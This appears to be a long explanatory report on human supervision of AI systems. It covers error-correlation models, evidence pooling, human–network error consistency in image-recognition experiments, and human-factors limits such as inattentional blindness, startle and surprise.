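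All of this assumes that readers keep treating the marks as before, but Strigini and colleagues warn that they may become complacent as an aid improves. An aid's effect can also vary between readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the decisions of 50 readers on 180 mammograms and found that a computer aid helped the less discriminating readers but hindered the more discriminating ones.

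Case mix matters even more when a system sends only its hard cases to a person, as a driverless car does when it asks a remote assistant for help. Littlewood and colleagues point out that one program's failure is evidence that the demand was difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. An AI's request for help is similar evidence that the case is hard.

In the example with error rates of 2% and 30%, suppose the AI can recognize its hard half and refers all of it to the person. If the same half is hard for her, her error rate rises from 16% to 30%, though her skill hasn't changed. The AI keeps the easy half and gets 2% of it wrong, so the overall error rate is 16%, the same as without her. If the opposite half is hard for her, she gets only 2% of the referred cases wrong, and the overall error rate falls to 2%.

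In practice, referring cases to a person may help somewhat even when people and the AI find the same cases hard, because a person with fewer cases can spend longer on each, and a remote human assistant can tell a self-driving car to wait.

In the models so far, a supervisor catches more mistakes when her errors differ from the AI's, but these models assume that she examines every case. The argument for similar errors was that a driver watches most closely when the road looks difficult to her. Suppose, then, that the supervisor attends to all of the half she finds hard but only 40% of the half she finds easy, and that she can't catch mistakes in cases she doesn't attend to.

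| Hard cases | AI mistakes caught if she always attends | AI mistakes caught if she attends to 40% of easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| The same half for both | 72% | 68% |
| Opposite halves | 96% | 41% |

The result reverses when her attention is limited. With these numbers, different errors are better only if she attends to more than about 71% of her easy cases. The exact threshold means little because it depends on the invented error rates, but a rater who checks every output is probably above it, and a driver on a long, quiet road may well be below it.

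### Pooling two judges' evidence

In the models above, each judge gives only a verdict. If the judges can also report how strong their evidence is, the stronger evidence can settle a disagreement. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how much this helps.

Suppose two equally able judges each have sensitivity d′, and we average their evidence about a scene. Scenes with and without an obstacle still differ by d′ on average, but some of the random variation cancels out. Its variance falls from 1 to (1 + r)/2, where r is the evidence correlation, measured among scenes of the same kind (all with an obstacle, or all without). Dividing d′ by the new standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the pair:

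d′(pair) = d′·√(2/(1+r))

With a neutral criterion and a d′ of 2, each judge is right 84% of the time. Together they are right 92% of the time if r = 0 and 88% if r = 0.5. If r = 1, they have the same evidence, so they stay at 84%.

The joint-error formula uses the error correlation, φ, which differs from the evidence correlation, r. For these two judges, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of about 0.28, and each shares 39% of the other's errors. Using 0.5 in the formula by mistake would give 58%. For judges who are each right about 98% of the time, the same r gives a φ of only about 0.16, because the conversion also depends on accuracy.

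Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated r for people and image classifiers. They had 145 people sort noisy pictures into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. They gave the same 4,800 pictures to five neural networks, each in four versions tuned to the noise to different degrees. They fitted a statistical model that combines the judgements of any two classifiers, human or machine. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Under the pair formula, our two 84% judges would reach about 88% with a correlation of 0.4 and 86% with a correlation of 0.7.

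The result suggests that a company can gain more by adding a person to a network than by adding a second network, even if the person is the less accurate of the two. But Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs beat both two people and two networks only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the network perform at similar levels.

We can illustrate this band by applying their formula to a task with two possible answers, using the correlations they assumed when they calculated it (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks). If a network is 90% accurate, a person must be at least about 82% accurate for the mixed pair to beat two such networks. If the person's evidence were uncorrelated with the network's, 70% would be enough.

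This test is stricter than the usual one for complementarity, which requires only that the human and the AI together beat the better of the two alone. Under ideal pooling, adding a weaker judge nearly always meets the usual standard, except when the ratio of the weaker judge's sensitivity to the stronger judge's is exactly r. If the ratio is below r, a higher correlation helps, because the weaker judge's evidence then mainly reveals noise that the two share, and the best rule subtracts it. Although a computer can apply such a rule, a supervisor probably couldn't do so in her head.

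Pooling also requires confidence ratings that reflect how likely each judgment is to be right. The accuracy of mixed pairs on the noisiest images fell from 74.8% to 63.6% when the model no longer used the person's and the network's confidence ratings or corrected for each one's typical mistakes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts the same model to people and language models.

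In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers show that how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can matter more than its accuracy. Their measure, d, is the gap between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations on a logit scale. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. By their formula, she and an AI that is 80% accurate with a d of 0.5 would together be 81% accurate. With an AI that is 75% accurate but has a d of 2, they would be 88% accurate, because the pair can rely on the AI when it is confident and on her when it isn't.

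### Is there a correlation at which pooling stops helping?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, state a theorem that if the error correlation reaches a certain threshold, no way of combining two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. There are good reasons not to rely on this result, although it would be useful to know such a threshold before hiring supervisors.

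Guo and colleagues say that their formula for the threshold is exact only for judges who are barely better than chance. For two judges with the same accuracy a, it reduces to a²/(1 − a). The threshold is 0.5 at 50% accuracy. Above about 62% accuracy, it exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, so it no longer rules anything out. Yet they also write that more accurate judges need a lower correlation, even though the threshold in their formula rises with accuracy. They give the example of two 75% accurate radiologists who supposedly can't gain anything at a correlation of 0.8, but the threshold from the formula is 2.25.

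Their formula for the accuracy of a team gives too high a figure even when the judges are only guessing. If two judges have no evidence and guess independently, each is right half the time, and the formula gives the pair an accuracy of 75%. No rule for combining their guesses can raise the pair's accuracy above 50%.

The pair formula for d′ also conflicts with the theorem. Suppose two equally able judges have some evidence, and it follows the correlated bell curves described above. Ideal pooling then always helps if r is below 1, because it multiplies d′ by √(2/(1+r)), which is greater than 1. The gain can be very small, though. At r = 0.9, our two 84% judges would reach only 85%.

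Guo and colleagues also analysed 4,000 human–AI pairs from the images collected by Steyvers and colleagues. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the remaining pairs gained 0.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that pairs with less correlated errors gain more, as the other models predict, but it doesn't show that improvement becomes impossible beyond some point.

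### When the human counts the same evidence twice

Ideal pooling gives an upper limit, and people may combine evidence much less well. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who forms her own view of a yes-or-no question, sees an AI's recommendation and then decides.

In their model, evidence comes in separate pieces called cues. For a physics question, these might be the relevant laws and memories of similar problems. The worker and the AI each have some cues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker also has. If they have the same number of cues, λ equals the evidence correlation r, and a worker who weighs everything correctly reaches the accuracy given by the pair formula.

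The worker may show correlation neglect, treating the AI's opinion as independent of her own when the two opinions rest partly on the same evidence. She may also trust the AI too little or too much. Kong and colleagues represent trust by a number, β, that multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence. β is 1 if she doesn't discount that evidence and below 1 if she undertrusts the AI.

Suppose a worker has 20 equally informative cues and the AI has 10, of which 9 are also hers. Between them they have 21 different cues. If she ignores the overlap and adds the AI's evidence to her own, 9 cues count twice and the other 12 count once. The total weight is 30 and the sum of the squared weights is 48, so her decision is as accurate as if she had 30²/48 = 18.75 equally weighted cues, which is fewer than the 20 she had without the AI.

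Her accuracy falls from 84.1% alone to 83.3% with the AI's recommendation. Counting every cue once would have raised it to 84.7%. The recommendation did contain new information, but she counted the shared cues twice and so gave too little weight to the 11 cues that only she had.

Kong and colleagues derive three regions from this model. In the complementarity region, the worker with the AI is more accurate than either alone. The worker alone is most accurate in the impairment region, and the AI alone is most accurate in the automation region. The table applies their formulas to a worker who is 84% accurate alone, neglects the overlap completely and has a β of 1.

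| Overlap (λ) | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | AI up to 94% accurate | AI above 94% |
| 0.7 | AI below 74% accurate | AI from 74% to 87% | AI above 87% |
| 0.9 | AI below 81% accurate | AI from 81% to 85% | AI above 85% |

Improving the AI can lower the worker's accuracy if the AI stays within the impairment region. At an overlap of 0.9, raising the AI's accuracy from 62% to 70% lowers the worker's from 83.5% to 83.1%, because the better AI gives her more evidence to double-count and too little new evidence to make up for it. Further improvement raises her accuracy, and once the AI passes 81% she does better with it than without it.

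These losses are small. With a β of 1, double-counting can never reduce this worker's accuracy by more than about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone, however large the overlap and whatever the AI's accuracy. When she and the AI are equally capable, neglect makes her overconfident but doesn't change her decisions, because the best rule also gives their evidence equal weight. Overconfidence could still be a problem for a supervisor who has to decide when to look again, and the accuracy figures don't measure that.

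Lower trust has mixed effects on a worker who neglects the overlap. Impairment is possible only when the overlap λ exceeds 1 − β/2, so halving her trust β from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. But she also makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI alone outperforms the pair sooner. Telling everyone to trust an AI fully would therefore be bad advice for some workers, even if the AI's evidence is informative.

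Making the AI larger won't necessarily reduce the overlap. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap equals the share of the pool that the worker already has, however many cues the AI draws. Reducing it requires training the AI on what people tend to miss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier version of the model and concludes that the AI alone will eventually outperform a worker using it if AIs keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. In both versions, this happens because the worker weighs the evidence imperfectly. A worker who weighed it correctly could never do worse than the AI alone.

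Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a data set of workers' answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of first and final answers from 315 workers.

| | Worker with AI | AI alone |
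|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Across both AIs, seeing a response raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. But GPT-4o was more accurate alone than with a worker, which puts it in the automation region. The workers must have changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With Llama, the difference was too small to tell whether the pair or the AI was better. Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably be much further into the automation region on questions like these.

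The estimated β was 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 with Llama. They attribute the drop to workers being able to read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which the rule could not do.

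The data are much less informative about double-counting. They rule out complete correlation neglect but don't show how well the workers accounted for the overlap. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and even in mathematics it was about 0.20. With a β of 0.285, impairment would require an overlap above 0.86. ChatBench therefore supports the finding that people underuse a strong AI, but it doesn't test the prediction that a weak AI with similar evidence makes them perform worse.

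## Image-recognition experiments on people and networks

The probability models calculate the number of missed mistakes from an error correlation, which has to be estimated from data. The best data come from image recognition, where researchers can show a person and a neural network the same pictures and record which ones each gets wrong.

### The matched design

Many of these experiments follow a procedure used at the University of Tübingen. A volunteer sits in a dark room, 107 cm from a calibrated screen. A picture just under 6 cm wide appears for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise. The volunteer then clicks one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The network classifies the same picture at the same resolution.

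The short exposure is meant to make the comparison fair. Most of the networks pass information once from input to output, whereas a brain can send signals back and process an image again. The noise patch limits this reprocessing.

The 16 categories are also a compromise. Researchers train many networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds that most people couldn't name. The experimenters therefore average a network's probabilities over all the breeds to get its score for "dog", and do the same for the other 15 categories.

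People and networks both get about 96% of undistorted photographs right, so the researchers make the task harder by blurring the images, adding noise, lowering the contrast, or reducing them to outlines or silhouettes. They also make "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

### Calculating error consistency

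Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency (κ) as a way to compare people and networks on such images. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the proportion of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that proportion would be if their errors were independent. For accuracies a and b, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

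For example, the two judges in the background section were both right on six of the ten road scenes they labelled and both wrong on two, so their observed agreement is 0.8. Each was 70% accurate, so their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A κ this high could arise by chance, because two unrelated judges with three errors each would share at least two of them about 18% of the time.

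κ equals the error correlation (φ) when two observers have the same error rate, and is closer to zero than φ when their error rates differ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ more intuitively for equally accurate observers. If one observer's result, right or wrong, is copied from the other's on some fraction of images and is independent on the rest, κ is that fraction.

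### Networks resemble each other more than they resemble people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared ten people with 16 standard convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. The table shows some of their results for cue-conflict images, where only the shape counted as the right answer.

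| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S, despite its brain-inspired design, made almost the same errors as ResNet-50. Networks were more consistent with each other than people were, including on outlines and silhouettes.

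The difference matters a great deal for supervision. People were right on about 78% of the cue-conflict images, and ResNet-50 on 18%. From these accuracies and the κ values above, we can calculate that a person would be right on about 75% of the images ResNet-50 got wrong, but CORnet-S on only about 5%.

The low κ between people and networks is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If one observer is right 78% of the time and the other 18%, they can agree on at most about 40% of images. Their accuracies alone would produce 32% agreement, so κ can't exceed about 0.12. The measured 0.068 is more than half of that. On outline drawings, where people were 87% accurate and ResNet-50 was 14% accurate, the maximum is about 0.05, so κ couldn't have been much above zero wherever the errors fell. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracies, so we should expect a higher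 κ between them than between a person and a network.

A low κ can be even more misleading than a low φ when the supervisor is bad. If a person is wrong on 10% of cases, including all of the 1% that the AI gets wrong, φ is about 0.30 but κ is only 0.17.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann did show that these networks failed on most of the altered images that people recognized, and that the networks tended to fail on the same images as each other. They concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. That seems right for the networks of the time, but the gap in accuracy supports this conclusion at least as well as κ does.

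### Larger models and more data

In a much larger follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 responses from 90 observers. By then the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, but their errors still differed from people's.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
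|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, had the highest κ with people of any model. If CLIP and a supervisor were each wrong on 30% of images, a κ of 0.281 would mean that the supervisor was also wrong on about half of the images CLIP got wrong. Noisy Student was much more accurate than AlexNet but had almost the same κ, so greater accuracy doesn't by itself make a model's errors more like people's.

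Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models had a higher κ on five sets of images (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, cue-conflict images and blurred images), where people were generally more accurate than the models. On the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people, greater accuracy brought no increase in κ. This pattern may be partly arithmetic, because the maximum κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's and falls as it moves beyond theirs.

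Geirhos and colleagues also tested why networks have so much in common. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different designs, but when both had been trained on ImageNet, their κ ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 across five types of image. The standard ResNet-50 and another ResNet-50 trained on photographs redone in the style of paintings had a κ of between 0.09 and 0.67, lower than the first pair on every type of image. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that happen to separate the categories in that data. If a company uses one network to check another, differences in their training data therefore probably matter more than differences in their design.

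### How precise the measurements are

Researchers published κ values for years without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew new random samples from the recorded trials, allowing repeats, recalculated κ for each sample, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With a true κ of 0.5 and 400 trials, they found an interval about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and models reported in 2021.

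When they applied this to the 2021 data, people were still more consistent with each other than models were with people, and CLIP was still the best model. But no model's interval was clearly separate from its neighbours' in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a widely used ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, any of the top ten models on this measure could have been second.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, and images on which observers are about 75% accurate. Many conditions in the 2021 experiments had only 160 to 640 images. We can rely on the experiments' averages for the broad comparison between people and networks, but not for choosing between two networks with κ values of 0.24 and 0.21.

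### Distortions that are new to modern models

The web is full of blurred and noisy pictures, so blur and noise may no longer be out-of-distribution for a model trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small photographs, and another covers it with stickers cut from other pictures. They tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also collected 11,400 responses from 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds rather than a fifth of a second.

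The best model did far better than the best person on three of the six distortions. They were about even on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one of these, which broke the image into bent vertical lines. The distorted images still contained usable information. When Li, Klein and colleagues trained one model on the same distortions, its accuracy on the sticker images rose from 25% to 67%.

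Even so, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models. Accuracy gaps may again have lowered some of these values. Still, the result suggests that the difference between people and models doesn't depend on the very short exposures of the earlier experiments.

Evidence on models that answer in words is more mixed. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe scenes. The newest gave descriptions similar to people's and detected objects accurately in most cases, even on a set of pictures where older models had done poorly. But *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) reports that on six chart-reading tests, every model's error pattern matched people's much less closely than the error patterns of two halves of the human participants matched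 each other. Both findings could be right, because reading charts and describing scenes are different tasks. A model can also describe most scenes as a person would and still fail on different scenes than people do.

### Failing on the same image and giving the same wrong answer

κ doesn't record which wrong answer an observer gives. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated both κ and misclassification agreement, which covers only the images that both observers get wrong:

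misclassification agreement = (observed proportion with the same wrong label − expected proportion) / (1 − expected proportion)

Suppose a person and a network both misclassify 100 images and give the same wrong label to 40 of them. If each spread its wrong answers evenly over the 16 categories, chance would produce about 6 matches, so misclassification agreement would be about 0.36.

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models on 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021. They compared the models with people separately on the images their difficulty scale classed as near-OOD and far-OOD, and left out the extreme-OOD images, on which people did no better than chance.

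In the near-OOD regime, where accuracy drops moderately, people tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues describe these images as containing "false leads", features that suggest a particular wrong category. In the far-OOD regime, where images were harder, people still failed on many of the same images but agreed less on the wrong labels. For low-contrast images, for example, they agreed closely on which ones they could identify but hardly at all on the wrong labels for the rest.

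Therefore, when a misleading cue fools both a supervisor and an AI, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look, as when both judges called the flooded lane "wet road". If an image is just too faint, they will more often give different wrong answers.

People's errors on two equally hard distortions also tended to be more alike than their errors on mild and severe versions of the same distortion. Averaging over all levels of blur, as earlier studies often did, can therefore combine quite different patterns of error.

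Xu and colleagues compared CNNs with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to the others, and with vision-language models such as CLIP. They ranked the models by averaging κ and misclassification agreement, then dividing by the same average for pairs of people.

| Regime | More like people | Less like people |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | Vision-language models and CNNs | Vision transformers |
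| Far-OOD | Vision-language models and vision transformers | CNNs |

The paper's abstract and statistical tests support the order shown here, although its introduction reverses CNNs and transformers. On heavily blurred or noisy images, κ between CNNs and people was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that CNNs depend more on fine texture, which severe distortion removes, while transformers can still use the coarse shapes that remain.

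There are reasons to be careful with this ranking. Transformers tended to be more accurate than CNNs on undistorted images, and CNNs struggled with heavy blur. Unequal accuracies limit the values κ can take, which could explain some of the reversal. Misclassification agreement doesn't have this limit, but it is based on fewer images. Xu and colleagues also counted EfficientNet, a CNN, among their nine transformers, although one model is unlikely to have changed the result. The vision-language models differed from the others in both training data and design, and Xu and colleagues say they can't tell which matters.

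None of the 31 models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. This human agreement, which Xu and colleagues call a ceiling, is better understood as a benchmark, because a model could in principle exceed it. Each person makes some idiosyncratic errors, which lower the agreement between any two people, so a model that reproduced only the errors people share could agree with each person more than they agree with each other.

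### Images designed to fool networks

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a network misclassify it. Several experiments have shown that the same alterations can also influence people a little, even though people usually see nothing wrong with the images. Before these experiments, adversarial images seemed the clearest example of an error that only machines make.

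In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more errors when the alteration was designed to fool networks than when the same alteration was added upside down, which shows that the effect wasn't just due to a messier picture.

In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two subtly altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. The researchers had altered one version to make networks answer "cat", and people chose that version more often than chance would predict.

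In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that had fooled networks, some of which looked like meaningless patterns, and asked which label a machine would give. People picked the machine's actual label more often than chance. The experiment tested whether people could predict a network's errors more than whether they would make the same errors themselves.

People and networks may overlap mainly in how they represent whole objects. *MAME* cites evidence that attacks on a network's high-level features can produce category changes that people also perceive. Its own experiments suggest that people and networks differ more in how they process simpler, low-level features such as edges.

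Together these experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivities, which is much weaker evidence than shared errors would be. Someone who finds one picture of a truck slightly more cat-like than another still sees a truck, while the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence, a mistake that a supervisor looking at the picture would catch.

### Training networks to see more like people

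Early attempts to make networks produce human-like errors concentrated on shape, because people mostly classify objects by shape whereas standard networks rely heavily on texture. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann examined networks trained on images with misleading textures. As the share of decisions based on shape rose from about 21% to 81%, κ with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.07 to 0.20. But a network that answers by shape also gets more of these images right, which raises the maximum possible κ.

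Networks that become more human-like in one way don't necessarily do so in others. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial alterations relied more on shape, as people do, but were more easily confused by ordinary distortions. Rotating images by 90 degrees halved the networks' accuracy.

A more recent approach trains models directly on human judgements. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people choose the odd one out of three pictures. When the pictures show a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture. Two of the researchers describe the work in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025).

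Millions of human judgements of this kind already existed, but they covered only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained directly on so few pictures would memorize them and lose some of its other abilities. The researchers therefore kept a large model fixed and trained a small additional component on the human judgements. They used the combined model to generate millions of human-like judgements about a million new pictures, then trained other models on those judgements.

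The retrained models agreed with people much more often about which objects are similar. They were better at learning a category from a single example and at classifying types of image that differed from their training data. They also tended to be less certain about choices that took people longer.

Lampinen and Greff report no κ values, and a model can agree with people about similarity without making the same errors. A model trained this way may make fewer errors, and a larger share of those may resemble human ones. For example, it might mistake a wolf for a dog rather than for a rug. Such mistakes could be easier to anticipate but harder to spot, because "dog" is a plausible answer. As far as these results show, nobody has tested this with supervisors yet.

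### From distorted photographs to the road

The pictures in the Tübingen experiments are distorted, but every one shows one of 16 familiar kinds of object. On the road, the view is often clear but the situation is new, as when ordinary cones close a lane in an unfamiliar arrangement. The experiments provide little evidence of how often people and networks would both misread such a scene.

The experiments also use still pictures, whereas a driver can watch a pale shape for two seconds and see it getting closer, which may correct her first impression. More time can help even with a still image. Klein and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ollikka and colleagues whose title reports that people beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, "given enough time". Results from images shown for a fifth of a second are therefore a better guide to a driver's first glance than to the judgement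 of a remote assistant or a rater.

Four to ten people took part in most of the Tübingen experiments, each giving hundreds of responses. This measures each person precisely but shows little about how much people vary. The differences can be large, with individual accuracy on the same outline drawings ranging from 61% to 96%. A company that hired the least and most accurate participants as supervisors would get very different results from each, even with the same AI.

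The forced choice kept people from answering "I don't know", an option that supervisors need. The instructions told people to give their best guess if unsure, so κ counts a blind guess and a confident mistake in the same way. A person who can't identify an object in the road can still decide that the car should slow down. Forced guessing can also make people's errors look less consistent than their perception is, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

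Finally, the comparison depends on how the pictures are chosen. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers kept cropping photographs until most people could no longer identify the object. The last small crop reduced human recognition by 71 percentage points on average, but machine recognition by only 14. The researchers concluded that people use features that machines don't. When a machine selected the crops instead, a deep network's recognition dropped fairly sharply and people's dropped only a little. People and the network each looked unusually sensitive on pictures chosen at the limit of their own ability.

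## Simulator and laboratory experiments on people facing the unexpected

In the image-recognition experiments, participants knew that a picture was about to appear and that they would have to name it. A supervisor usually gets no such warning. She may look at an unexpected object without noticing it, be startled by a bang or a lurch, or notice the event but keep misinterpreting it. These failures have different causes and last for different times, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

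### Looking without noticing

People who are concentrating on a task often fail to notice something in plain view, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested whether it also affects experts. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it.

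The radiologists could scroll through the images for as long as they liked, and the 20 who missed the gorilla scrolled past it more than four times on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*. All 20 saw it when the researchers showed them the image again. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that eye tracking showed 12 of them had looked directly at it. The gorilla may have been easier to disregard because it was dark and the nodules were bright.

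Expertise seems to offer little protection against missing unexpected objects. Drew and colleagues also tested 25 adults with no medical training, all of whom missed the gorilla, according to National Geographic. But *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies covering 1,153 people and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Robson and Tangen think this reflects skill, because experts learn to filter out whatever doesn't help them match prints.

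A supervisor can't filter as safely, because she doesn't know in advance what will matter. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. One photograph contained an unexpected person. When the person was a child running toward the road, 10% of participants didn't report it, compared with more than half when it was an adult or child standing close by. Participants may have noticed the running child more often because they were looking for hazards and a running child is an obvious one.

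Inattentional blindness also differs from the low-prevalence effect. People who miss rare targets know what they are looking for and could lower their criterion for reporting them, whereas the radiologists had not been asked to look for a gorilla.

A supervisor and an AI need not share this failure. A typical object detector scores the whole image for every category it has, however many other objects are in view, so it could find a pedestrian whom a driver overlooked while watching a cyclist. It might still miss the gorilla, but only because it had no suitable category.

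### The startle reflex

Startle is a fast, involuntary reflex to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a pistol shot. Landman (2019), in a doctoral thesis on airline pilots, puts the first measurable responses at 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. The eyes blink, the muscles of the face and neck tighten, and the person stops what they were doing. A mild reflex lasts less than a second and a strong one up to 1.5 seconds, according to *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM for EASA, the European aviation safety regulator.

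The brain processes the stimulus along two routes. A quick, crude signal reaches the amygdala, which starts the body's alarm response, while the cortex analyses the stimulus more slowly and thoroughly. If the cortex finds no danger, the alarm subsides. If the danger looks real or the situation remains unclear, the person stays under stress, with a faster heartbeat and less control over her attention.

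Startle doesn't require surprise. People flinch at a loud noise even when someone has told them it is coming, and a lightning strike can startle a pilot who knows she is flying through a thunderstorm.

The reflex is brief, but it can affect performance for longer. In an early laboratory study by Sternbach, a loud sound disrupted students' ability to press a key. Those who recovered slowly also showed larger rises in heart rate and blood pressure. Thackray and Touchstone compared a startling noise with a quieter, merely surprising one during simulated air traffic control. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that in this early work, disruption lasted 1 to 3 seconds for simple reactions and 30 to 60 seconds for information processing.

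Those longer figures may not apply everywhere. In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) gave people a mental task in a laboratory and found that performance did not worsen after a startling sound and even improved slightly when the task was demanding. People may recover quickly when they have only one thing to do and are not under threat.

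The startle reflex alone could use up much of the time available to a driver with a second or two to act, but it hardly matters to a rater at a desk. A misclassification is silent, so it will not startle anyone until the car swerves or an alarm sounds. Alarms are a particular difficulty because engineers make them loud to get an immediate response. According to the EASA study, nobody had investigated whether cockpit warnings cause startle or surprise when a pilot's arousal is very low or very high.

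### Holding on to the wrong explanation

Surprise is a reaction to an event that contradicts what a person expected, with or without startle. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, explain it with a model built around "frames". A frame is a body of previously learned knowledge that a person uses to interpret a situation and decide what to do. Applied to a driver supervising an automated car near a row of cones, the model works roughly as follows:

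1. She interprets the scene through her current frame, which is that the car has detected the cones and will change lanes.
2. The car keeps going straight. This contradicts her frame and surprises her.
3. If the mismatch looks dangerous, it may also startle her and put her under stress.
4. She searches for an explanation that fits. She may only need to adjust her frame (the car is changing lanes late), or she may need a new one (the car hasn't recognized the closure).
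5. If the new frame fits, she can draw on what she knows about such situations and act. If she can't find one, she remains confused, and if she picks a wrong one, she may act confidently and make things worse.

Stress is most harmful at the fourth step. It occupies working memory and draws attention to whatever is most conspicuous, when the driver needs to search for facts that distinguish one explanation from another. Fatigue, poor knowledge of the system and unclear displays also make the search harder. Landman's thesis therefore attributes confusion in emergencies mainly to the mismatch between frame and situation, rather than to stress overwhelming the person.

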